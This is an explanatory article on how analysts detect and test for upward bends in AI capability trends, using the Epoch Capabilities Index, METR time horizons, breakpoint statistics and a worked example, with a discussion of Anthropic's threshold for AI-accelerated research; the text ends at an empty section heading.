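# Sudden upward bends in AI capability trends: how they are detected and why their causes are hard to establish

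## What a capability trend is and what it means for it to bend

An AI capability trend is the change over time in a measure of the best AI systems' ability. When researchers plot this measure on suitable axes, the points often lie close to a straight line for years. Sometimes the line then seems to bend upward, and researchers have to work out whether progress has really sped up and, if so, why. The usual candidate explanations are more computing power, better algorithms, better data, heavier training in the later stages of building a model, and AI systems doing part of the research on their successors.

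### How a model comes about, and why only the best ones count

The AI systems discussed here are large language models, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers build them in two stages. In pretraining, the network adjusts its numbers to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but mostly just continues whatever text it gets. Post-training teaches the base model to answer questions and carry out tasks. Most post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This method has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to show, as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom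 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A gain in capability can therefore come from either stage, and progress may well speed up in some kinds of work but not in others.

Companies sell small, cheap models alongside their strongest ones. The average score of all models on the market would therefore fall whenever a company released several small ones, even if the best models were as capable as before. To avoid this, analysts plot the best score reached by any model released up to a given date, for one company or for the whole industry. This running record is called the capability frontier. It stays flat until a model sets a new record, then steps up, and the trend is a line drawn through these steps.

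Trend charts use release date as the horizontal axis mostly because companies rarely publish when they finished training a model. They may hold a finished model back for months. If that delay shrinks, the points shift to the left and progress looks faster for a while, even though the research hasn't changed.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The obvious vertical axis is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of test problems that a model gets right, but each benchmark is informative for only a limited time. Models of very different ability can all score near 0% or all score near 100%, and models now move between these extremes so quickly that no single benchmark covers much of the history.

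Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, gets around this by stitching many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method resembles item response theory, a body of statistics familiar from school and university testing, which estimates the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question at the same time from the record of who got what right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put AI models in the place of pupils and whole benchmarks in the place of questions:

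score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which is high when its problems are all about equally hard. The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, so the score can be read as a probability of success. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty gets half the problems right. With a slope of 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88% and a model four units above it scores 98%. The same two-unit gain adds 38 percentage points from the middle of the curve but only 10 near the top, which is why raw scores make progress seem to stall.

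The fit works because different models have been tested on some of the same benchmarks. If GPT-4 and a second model share one benchmark, and the second model and a third share another, the fit can place GPT-4 and the third model on the same scale even though they have no benchmark in common. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. According to Epoch AI, the live index uses 41 benchmarks.

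The data don't determine the zero or the unit of this scale. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* sets the zero and the unit by convention, placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. A score of 160 or a rise of ten points a year therefore means nothing by itself. We can still say that a trend is twice as steep as an earlier one, because the unit cancels out of the ratio.

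A straight line on the ECI means that the frontier's odds of success on a given benchmark are multiplied by the same factor each year. This is because the formula can be rearranged so that the logarithm of the odds equals α × (C − D), which means each added unit of capability multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. On one benchmark, for example, the frontier's score might rise from 20% to 50% in one year and from 50% to 80% in the next, as the odds quadruple each year from 1:4 to 1:1 to 4:1.

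Ho and colleagues say that ability is not a single quantity, although the analysis above treats it as one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than their fit predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which involves images as well as text, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Google's Gemini models did better. A company that shifts its effort toward the kinds of problems that make up most of the index could therefore raise its score faster without its models improving faster at everything else.

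### Time horizon and pretraining loss

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a narrower range of abilities, but in a unit that anyone can understand. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. METR researcher David Rein gives examples of tasks of different lengths in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview on the podcast AXRP. Choosing which file in a short list is most likely to contain a password takes a person a few seconds. Writing a short script to process a small table of data takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. Repairing a neural network after someone has scrambled its embeddings, the numerical codes it uses for words, takes an engineer about eight hours.

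METR times skilled people on each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of human time. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The log-odds of success on a task of t minutes are a − b × log₂(t), which reach zero, a 50% chance, at t = 2^(a/b). With a = 6 and b = 1, the horizon is 64 minutes, and raising a to 7 doubles it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this is also item response theory, with human time as a proxy for difficulty.

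Analysts plot the horizon on a logarithmic axis, where a straight line means a constant doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, which means it has slightly more than tripled each year. If the slope doubled, the doubling time would halve to about three and a half months.

The tasks used to measure time horizons are mostly software and research engineering, so a four-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do whatever a person does in four hours. Horizons in mathematics are fairly similar, but METR (2026) puts those for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower.

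Pretraining loss measures only the base model. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next in text it had not seen, so lower is better. Its exponential, called perplexity, is easier to interpret. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens. Cutting perplexity by 10% lowers the loss by 0.105, whether the cut is from 8 to 7.2 or from 4 to 3.6. A straight line on a plot of loss over time therefore means that perplexity falls by a constant percentage each year. If progress speeds up, the line falls more steeply.

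The line cannot stay straight forever, because some of what people write is unpredictable, which puts a floor under the loss. Under the standard scaling laws, which relate loss to training compute, the loss approaches that floor ever more slowly even while compute grows by a constant factor each year. A straight line would therefore already be better than expected. The measure also leaves out the gains from post-training, which are now large.

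The ECI and the time horizon move together. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale predicts the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). The frontier on that scale was rising by 0.55 units a year, which by their conversion multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6 each year. When Epoch launched the ECI, a 5-point rise corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

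### Equal steps on the page need not be equal steps in ability

Epoch says that a 10-point gain on the ECI is, in theory, equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. This matters more for trends than for rankings, because a ranking depends only on the order of the scores, while a claim that progress has sped up also depends on the distances between them. Stretching the upper part of the scale, for example, turns a straight trend line into an upward bend.

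*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows that the estimated distances between models can change substantially even when their order barely does. The paper estimates model quality from benchmark results and uses it to track the price of AI services at constant quality. Removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning that their problems may have leaked into training data, barely changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998). But it shifted the estimated rate of price change by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a headline decline of 0.73. The usual defense of a benchmark index is that the ranking survives the removal of a few tests, but that doesn't show that a slope estimated from the index is reliable.

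The time horizon has a similar problem. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data for 26 models and 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises in step with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look identical on the plot. A developer improving at a steady pace would appear to move quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range and then slow down. Frontier models crossed that range between GPT-4, at 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at around 50, so some of the apparent speed of progress in those two years may come from the choice of tasks.

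Errors in the human timings affect the slope of a trend less than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in those timings included. A systematic error as large as the spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. An error that affects all tasks equally shifts the whole line without changing its slope, but the slope would change if the error grew with task length. This could happen if, for instance, METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, but the public data do not allow a test of that.

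### Jumps, bends and curves

Suppose that the frontier has been gaining 10 points a year on some index. It can then leave its old path in three ways.

| Shape | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 |
| Jump | 100 | 110 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
| Bend | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 160 |
| Continuous curve | 100 | 110 | 122 | 136 | 152 |

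A jump is a one-time gain in level. In the table, an exceptional model adds 10 extra points in year 2, after which the frontier goes back to gaining 10 points a year and its lead over the old trend stays at 10 points. A bend is a lasting change of slope, and the date when the slope changes is its breakpoint. In the table, the breakpoint is year 2, and the frontier gains 20 points a year from then on. The slope ratio, the new slope divided by the old, is 2, and the lead over the old trend widens every year. On a continuous curve, the yearly gain keeps growing, from 10 to 12 to 14 to 16 points, so there is no breakpoint and no single slope ratio.

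In year 3 the jump and the bend are both at 140, so an analyst with only that year's record could not tell them apart. In year 4 the jump and the curve differ by 2 points, a small gap when the scores are uncertain. Real analysts faced this problem in November 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI against a previous record of 169. That was above the trend, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called it "just one data point". Telling the shapes apart requires later models and a statistical test.

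Most analyses look for a bend because a line with one breakpoint is simple to fit. Ho and colleagues concede that a real acceleration might be more continuous. If AI systems take over research work gradually, the trend will probably follow a curve, and any breakpoint fitted to it would be a convenient simplification that doesn't mark a sudden change.

### Whether the pace changed, and what changed it

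Even when researchers are certain that a trend has bent, they may not know why. They often combine the inputs to a model into a single measure called effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose that a company's training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, so that effective compute grows ninefold. If either one starts to grow ninefold a year while the other keeps tripling, effective compute grows 27-fold. The capability plot could look the same in both cases. And if the algorithms did improve faster, the reason might be a hiring spree, a lucky idea, or AI systems that write and run the experiments.

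AI could also be speeding up research considerably while the trend stays straight, if the supply of chips is growing more slowly or the remaining ideas are harder to find. The quantity of interest is the AI-attributable acceleration, the part of a faster pace that would disappear if AI did none of the research work. A capability plot can't show this because it depends on what would have happened without AI's work, which nobody can observe.

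The cause of a bend matters because it affects how long the faster progress will last. A speedup from a burst of spending lasts about as long as the spending. If better AI is speeding up AI research, progress could keep accelerating, which would leave less and less time for safety work or legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants the law to impose speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Those limits would be of little use without an agreed way to measure the speed of AI progress.

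Anthropic has already written such a reading into its own rules. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect on July 8, 2026. Its threshold for automated research is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost. It is also met by a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has two conditions:

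- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities, compared both with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest extended rate it has seen without significant AI contributions to AI research. "Extended" means over at least three model generations.
- It must be plausible that the doubling is substantially attributable to the automation of research or engineering, as opposed to more staff, more compute or general productivity, such that a continuing trend would probably bring still greater acceleration.

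A footnote defines doubling as making as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline rate. If effective compute grows ninefold a year at baseline, doubling the rate means growth of about 81-fold a year (9 × 9), which doubles the slope on a logarithmic axis. This is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. An earlier wording allowed that second reading, but Anthropic (2026) ruled it out in April.

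Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, divides the definition into the same two parts, pace and cause, which have quite different standards of proof. The pace must double from a demanding baseline. If an earlier change, unrelated to AI doing research, had already raised progress from 10 points a year to 15 and held it there for three generations, the threshold would be 30 points a year instead of 20. For cause, a "plausible" explanation is enough. The words "or expect" also allow a forecast to be used instead of a measurement. Anthropic declared the threshold met in November 2026 based on models it had yet to build, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, while METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed it.

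## How to test for a change of slope and tell it from a single jump

To test for a bend, researchers compare how well a single straight line and a line that becomes steeper at some date fit the same capability frontier scores. Fitting the lines is easy, but it is much harder to decide how much better the bent line must fit for the difference to be meaningful, and whether the steeper slope reflects faster progress or just one unusually good model.

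### Fitting one line, then two

The analyst first sets aside every model that did not raise the record when it came out, and fits one line to the rest:

y = a + b × t

Here y is a model's score, t is its release date in years and b is the slope in points a year. Least squares, the standard fitting method, finds the a and b that minimize the squared error, which is the sum of the squared gaps between the scores and the line.

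The second fit lets the slope change at a breakpoint τ:

y = a + b × t + d × max(0, t − τ)

The last term is zero up to τ and then grows by d each year, so the slope is b before the breakpoint and b + d after it. The two pieces meet at τ, and the slope ratio is (b + d) / b.

The breakpoint date τ isn't known beforehand, but ordinary regression can fit the lines for any given τ. A program can therefore try every plausible date, fit the lines for each, and keep the date with the smallest squared error. Ho and colleagues estimate the breakpoint this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview instead tries three breakpoints, one at each of the three preceding models. The slope ratio at one breakpoint was more than twice the ratio at another.

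Joined lines leave no room for a jump. If the frontier rises 6 points overnight and then carries on as before, this model can only express the 6 points as slope. A variant adds a free change of level:

y = a + b × t + c × step(t ≥ τ) + d × max(0, t − τ)

The step is 0 before the breakpoint and 1 from then on, so c is the size of the jump and d is the change of slope. A pure jump has d = 0, and a pure bend has c = 0. Fitting this model is the same as fitting a separate line to each side of the breakpoint.

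Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also fits separate lines, but it splits the models by kind instead of by date. One line is for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the other is for the rest. There were several months when companies were releasing both kinds, so no single date separates them cleanly.

### Why a better fit proves little

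Two joined lines always fit past data at least as well as one, because a single line is the special case d = 0. With noisy scores, they almost always fit slightly better. Searching over dates makes this problem worse, because the analyst reports whichever date happens to fit the noise best.

One remedy is to penalize the extra parameters, as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does. The BIC is n × ln(S / n) + k × ln(n), where n is the number of AI models, S the squared error and k the number of parameters, and the fit with the lower BIC is preferred. The joined model has two parameters that the single line lacks, d and τ, so with ten AI models on the chart it must cut the squared error by at least 37% to be preferred. Epoch AI uses the BIC to decide whether one of its curves should have a breakpoint. The penalty is probably too small, though, because it treats τ as an ordinary parameter,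 and choosing τ freely from many dates gives more room to fit noise than an ordinary parameter does.

A structural-break test deals with the search directly. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how efficiently AI models choose machine-learning experiments compared with human experts. Their main measure is the compute multiplier. A model with a multiplier of 2 reaches the experts' result with half the computing time. They plotted the logarithm of the multiplier for 17 frontier models and, at each release date with at least three models on either side, compared one line with two separate lines:

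F = ((S₁ − S₂) / 2) / (S₂ / (n − 4))

S₁ is the squared error of the single line, and S₂ is the squared error of the two lines. F is large when the two extra coefficients remove a lot of error compared with what remains. The highest value of F was 26.5, at the release of GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025.

The highest of about a dozen F values will be fairly large even when nothing has changed, so the usual tables for F do not apply. Jaffe and Sherburn made 3,000 artificial series with no break by taking the single line and adding gaps drawn at random from those between the real data and the line. They ran the full search on every series, and fewer than one in a thousand had a highest F value as large as the real one.

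The performance multiplier, a second measure from the same experiments, compares the quality of the final results and ignores how much computing time they took. Its F also peaked in December 2025, at 7.2. If the researchers had named that date in advance, the standard table would have given a probability of about 0.8% of a value this high arising by chance, which most people would call a clear break. Accounting for the search over dates raised the probability to 12%, and Jaffe and Sherburn kept the single line. They found no significant bend on this measure, even though the first measure showed one for the same models in the same runs.

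Even a convincing test leaves the new slope uncertain. Jaffe and Sherburn measured this uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on random redraws of the data. They redrew the tasks and then the runs within each task 1,000 times, searching for the breakpoint again each time. After the break, the compute multiplier doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before it. Only 48% of the redraws put the break on the same date, and another 20% put it three months later, at GPT-5.4. Holding the date fixed narrowed the interval to 2.3 to 4.8 months, which understates the uncertainty in the slope.

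The date of a break matters when looking for its cause, because an explanation that fits a break in December may not fit one in March. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the industry's 2024 bend to April on the ECI and to October on METR's time horizon.

This bootstrap resamples the tasks but always keeps the same 17 models, so it cannot show how the result would differ if the companies had released a different set. Dropping models is a rough check. Without the two newest, 82% of the resamples still showed a break, compared with at least 91% in every other variation Jaffe and Sherburn tried.

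They also refitted the trend with the two lines forced to meet at the break. The typical doubling time after the break then shortened slightly, from 2.7 months to 2.5. A small jump at the break would have this effect, because the second line has to start from the old level and the jump makes its slope steeper. Since the two figures are so close, a jump cannot account for much of the bend.

### Testing the lines on models they have not seen

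Analysts can also judge a fitted line by its forecasts. In cross-validation, they hide some of the data, fit the curves to the rest and compare the predictions with the hidden data. For a trend over time, the hidden data should come later than the data used for fitting, because earlier points are easy to predict when the fit already includes later ones.

Epoch AI tested eight curves this way, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a finite date. For the ECI, the analysts first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and used it to predict the scores of later models. They then added one more model to the fitting data and repeated the exercise. Before comparing the curves, they chose errors over the next six months as the main measure, which kept them from picking whichever horizon favored a preferred curve.

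They then removed single observations to see whether the ranking changed. On any one measure, several accelerating curves did about equally well. Cross-validation can therefore favor acceleration without showing whether the trend has a breakpoint or curves upward throughout.

It also needs a lot of data from after the bend, because some of the later models are needed to estimate the new slope and others to test it. If the bend is three months old, there may be no models left for testing.

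A walk-forward check tests whether every impressive new model looks like a bend in the month it comes out. The analyst repeats the test for each past release, using only the data available at the time. If half of the earlier releases had produced a slope ratio above 2 that later disappeared, a similar ratio for the next release would be weak evidence of a lasting bend. Anthropic refitted its whole index at each past release date instead of just cutting off the later part of today's chart, because adding new models and benchmarks to the index can change an old model's score.

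All these tests assume that the vertical scale is uniform. If part of it is stretched or squeezed, as Nguyen and Fithian found for time horizons between 2 and 30 minutes, a bend can pass every test even though the pace of progress has not changed.

### How soon a simulated acceleration shows up

Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data. They made model capability rise linearly until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and then faster by a chosen factor. The difficulty of new benchmarks kept rising at the old rate. Their example had 30 benchmarks. Its 600 models were scattered at random over ten years, and each took a random quarter of the benchmarks. They discarded scores below 5% or above 95%. They also added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 units to capability, about a month's progress at the historical rate.

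The fitting procedure takes only the benchmark scores as input. It estimates capabilities from them, picks out the frontier, fits two joined lines and finds the breakpoint. An acceleration counts as detected when the slope ratio exceeds a threshold.

With baseline errors and all models accelerating, the method detected a doubling of the slope within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which became 4.1 times as long on average when errors rose from half the baseline to four times the baseline. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference, and the method detected a fourfold speedup only slightly sooner than a twofold or eightfold one. It isn't entirely clear which runs these averages cover, because the main text describes accelerations of 2, 4 and 8 times while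 the appendix lists 2.5 and 5.

The method is fast but has a high rate of false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose that real doublings occur in 10 of every 100 periods monitored, and that the method catches all of them. It would also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90 periods, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be genuine. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging cases to investigate. Epoch AI's shorter summary gives the two-to-three-month figure without the false-alarm rate, which makes the method sound much more dependable than it is.

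A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real changes. On the actual industry data, the slope ratio was 1.95, just below the threshold of 2, so the method did not detect the 2024 acceleration. The 0.05 shortfall matters little, and the estimated ratio with its uncertainty is more useful than a yes-or-no result.

The simulations have a more serious gap for anyone looking at a single company, because every simulated acceleration was a change of slope with no jump. They therefore show how quickly the method detects a change, but not whether it can tell a bend from a jump caused by one exceptional model.

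### A worked example

In this invented example, a company's frontier rises 14 points a year, with models scoring 100, 107 and 114 at years 0, 0.5 and 1.0. At year 1.2 the company releases a model that scores 122.8. The old trend would have given 116.8, so the new model is 6 points above that trend.

An analyst who places the breakpoint at the year-1.0 model measures a rise of 8.8 points in 0.2 years, or 44 points a year. Dividing by the old slope of 14 gives a slope ratio of 3.1, but this estimate depends on a single model and a short interval. Two more models then come out, at years 1.7 and 2.2. They score 129.8 and 136.8 if the old slope resumes from the new level, or 136.8 and 150.8 if the slope has doubled to 28 points a year.

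| How the analyst measures the new slope | Slope ratio if the old slope resumes | Slope ratio if the slope has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| From year 1.0 to year 1.2 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| From year 1.0 to year 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| From year 1.0 to year 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Line fitted only to the models from year 1.2 on | 1.0 | 2.0 |

At year 1.2 the two histories are identical, so no statistical method could tell them apart. They then diverge, but the jump continues to inflate the ratio measured from the year-1.0 model for a long time. If only a jump occurred, the ratio after T years is 1 + 6 / (14 × T), which is still about 1.2 after two years. An analyst could easily mistake that for a modest, lasting acceleration.

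The last row leaves out the rise from 114 to 122.8. A line through the models from year 1.2 on has a slope of 14 if there was only a jump and 28 if progress has sped up. The free-level model separates the two in the same way, since the 6 points go into c and only a lasting change in slope goes into d.

The joined model also does badly here, though less obviously. When fitted to all six AI models in the jump history with a breakpoint at year 1.0, it spreads the jump over the whole record and gives slopes of 16.8 and 17.9, a ratio of about 1.07. Its squared error is 16.8, hardly better than the 17.1 of a single line, and a breakpoint at year 1.2 fits exactly as well but implies a slight slowdown. The free-level model fits the same six points perfectly. The joined model therefore first shows the jump as a tripling of the slope and later shows almost no change.

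Real scores contain errors, so the last row of the table would be less tidy. In June 2026, for example, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 an ECI score of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, which corresponds to a standard error of about 2 points. If every score in the example had an independent error of that size, the slope between years 1.2 and 1.7 would have a standard error of 5.7 points a year. The two histories, 14 points a year apart, would then differ by about 2.5 standard errors. By year 2.2 they would differ by 5. Even with careful statistics, anyone would need perhaps another year of the company's releases to be confident.

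Even this is slightly optimistic. The analyst noticed the year-1.2 model because it scored so high, and some of its lead may be luck. If so, a line that starts at that score starts too high, which makes the later slope look too flat. Starting from the next model would be safer, but it means waiting even longer.

One commenter on *METR Time Horizons* looked at the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. The commenter said it stagnated after GPT-4, climbed fast while companies scaled up reinforcement learning, and then returned to its earlier slope from a higher level. On that reading, reinforcement learning produced a jump spread over several releases, and an analyst whose data ended during the climb would have called it a bend.

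### How the choice of models and dates can create or hide a bend

The statistics above start from a list of models and release dates, and decisions about that list can matter as much as the choice of test. According to Epoch AI, only five models set frontier records on the ECI between March 2023 and August 2024, starting with GPT-4 at 126.2 and ending with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, a slope of 3 points a year. But the 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If its true score were at the bottom of that interval, the early slope would be about 7 points a year, and if it were at the top, the slope would be zero. Because the slope ratio divides the later slope by the early one, a later slope of 14 points a year could be slightly less than a doubling or a very large acceleration.

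A short record from before a bend can also keep a test from detecting it. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could not rule out that the test had missed an acceleration.

Uneven release dates make this worse. Nearly a year passed between GPT-4 and the next ECI record, Claude 3 Opus, which was only 0.3 points higher. Starting the chart at Claude 3 Opus instead of GPT-4 raises the early slope, measured up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 3 points a year to about 11. The later slope is 14, so the ratio of the later slope to the early one falls from about 4.7 to 1.2, and the bend nearly vanishes.

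More frequent releases can look like faster progress even if laboratories improve at a constant pace. Suppose a company's best internal system gains 14 points a year and is released once a year. On average, the public record is half a year old and 7 points behind the internal system. If the company switches to quarterly releases, the average lag drops to less than 2 points. The daily record climbs about 5 extra points during the switch, which may look like a bend on a chart that covers a short period. To deal with this, Epoch AI draws a straight line from each record to the next instead of holding the old score flat until the next release.

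Holding back a finished model has the opposite effect. If the company in the worked example had delayed its year-1.2 model until year 1.4, the first slope ratio would have been 1.6 instead of 3.1. It may also be unclear which date to use. Claude Mythos Preview became available inside Anthropic on February 24, 2026, and the company published its system card on April 7. On a chart where the previous record is only a couple of months old, those six weeks change the slope a lot. The choice of whether to include unreleased models can also affect the result. METR's figure for Anthropic's acceleration in October 2026 was higher than the company's own, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models, according to the website Globaia.

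Counting only record-setters introduces its own bias. A record depends partly on skill and partly on luck, and the more models compete, the more likely it is that one gets a lucky score. With errors of 2 points, the best score among two equally capable models will on average be about 1 point too high, and among ten it will be about 3 points too high. As more companies reach the frontier, the record gradually rises by a couple of points even if no model is better than before.

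Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways to see whether such choices changed its conclusions, and the broad conclusions held in all four. One version kept only models that set a record, another kept the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind whether or not they set a record, and the other two tracked the record day by day.

The second of those versions is especially useful just after a suspected jump. In the worked example, a company that fell back to its old trend would need about five months to match its own exceptional model. Anything it released before then would score below the record, so a frontier-only chart would leave it out. But a model scoring 121.0 at year 1.5, exactly on the old line, would be the best available evidence that the year-1.2 model was a one-off.

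## Public benchmarks: the industry-wide bend of 2024

The best-documented bend in AI capabilities dates from 2024 and appears when analysts pool models from all companies. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI fitted two joined lines to the ECI frontier from December 2021 to December 2025. The frontier rose 8.3 points a year until April 8, 2024, and 15.5 points a year after that, a slope ratio of 1.85.

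### How firm the April 2024 breakpoint is

Epoch's data covered 149 models, but the fit used only the 17 that set a record. Fitting two lines instead of one cut the squared error by about 42%. The BIC favors the bend because, with 17 points, it requires a cut of at least 28%. Epoch converted the gap between the two BIC values into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning the scores are 5.7 times as likely under the bent line as under the straight one. A reader who started at even odds would put the chance of a bend at about 85%. The BIC doesn't fully penalize the search over breakpoints, so the real figure is probably somewhat lower.

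Epoch also repeated the analysis on 2,000 random redraws of the data, and the two-line fit had the better BIC in about 80% of them. The 90% interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint. We can therefore be fairly sure that the pace rose, but not by how much, and the date could be off by a year.

The scores from before 2023 are the least reliable. Few of today's benchmarks have results for models that old, so Epoch includes those models if they have results on three benchmarks instead of the usual four, and it advises caution with their scores. Megatron-Turing NLG, a Microsoft and Nvidia model that Epoch dates to January 2022, scores 110, with an interval from 94 to 127, so it could have been far behind GPT-4, which scores 125.8, or slightly ahead of it. Epoch says that its conclusions don't change substantially without the early data.

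The early slope of 8.3 also averages two very different periods. Between Google's GLaM in December 2021 and GPT-4 in March 2023, the record rose by about 13 points a year, not much slower than after the bend. It then rose by less than a point in almost a year. As a result, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both lie more than 5 points above the fitted line. The same scores could also be read as a fast trend that paused in 2023 and then resumed, in which case 2024 was a return to an earlier pace. The intervals on the early scores are too wide to tell which reading is right.

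### Why the newer figures are 14 and 6

In September 2026 Epoch AI published newer figures of 14 points a year for reasoning models since September 2024 and 6 for non-reasoning models. The pace roughly doubles in both analyses, but they measure slightly different things.

The newer analysis starts with GPT-4, and leaving out the fast climb of 2022 lowers its early slope. It also fits the two lines separately. On September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6. Joined lines can't include a jump, so fitting them to data with this gap of almost 5 points makes the later line too steep. In the December 2025 data, a separate line through the record-setters from o1-mini onward rises about 13.5 points a year, compared with 15.5 for the joined line. The jump probably also helps explain why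 the joined fit puts the bend in April, five months before the first reasoning models.

Reasoning models don't explain the whole bend, because non-reasoning models sped up too. The best non-reasoning score rose by 0.3 points in the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and by 11 points in the year between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4.5. The trend line for non-reasoning models runs until GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so its slope of 6 includes that faster year and is not simply the pace before the bend.

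The 14-point line is the better baseline for judging later models because it describes the pace after the jump and its 13 record-setters extend to June 2026.

### Eight curves on four metrics

Epoch AI's first analysis compared a bend with a straight line but not with a smooth acceleration. Epoch's April 2026 study added that comparison by testing eight candidate curves. In the formulas, t is time in years since the first observation.

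| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | A separate line for each kind of model | Can jump and change slope |
| Joined lines | One line, or two if the BIC prefers them | Can change slope once, without a jump |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
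| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rises steadily, depending on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b / (t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

Epoch fitted each curve to four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. It scored the curves on their six-month forecasts, then reran the comparison with some of the data removed. Epoch counted a curve among the best performers if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns.

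The two separate lines fit the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index best. The line for reasoning models starts higher than the other and is two to three times as steep. No other curve on the list can show both a jump in level and a change in slope, and the smooth curves have to spread a sudden gain over several years.

The split relies on hindsight, though. It requires labeling each model as reasoning or non-reasoning, and nobody fitting curves in June 2024, when the ECI test begins, could have known that a new kind of model would arrive in September. Its success shows that a jump plus a steeper slope describes the record well, but not that the slope will stay constant. On each metric, some steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well.

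On the WeirdML index, a single straight line fit best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code for this benchmark and cannot use outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. If so, the missing bend means that the faster progress did not carry over to a related kind of programming. But the record from before reasoning models is short and could have hidden a bend, and the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

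### The time horizon since 2024

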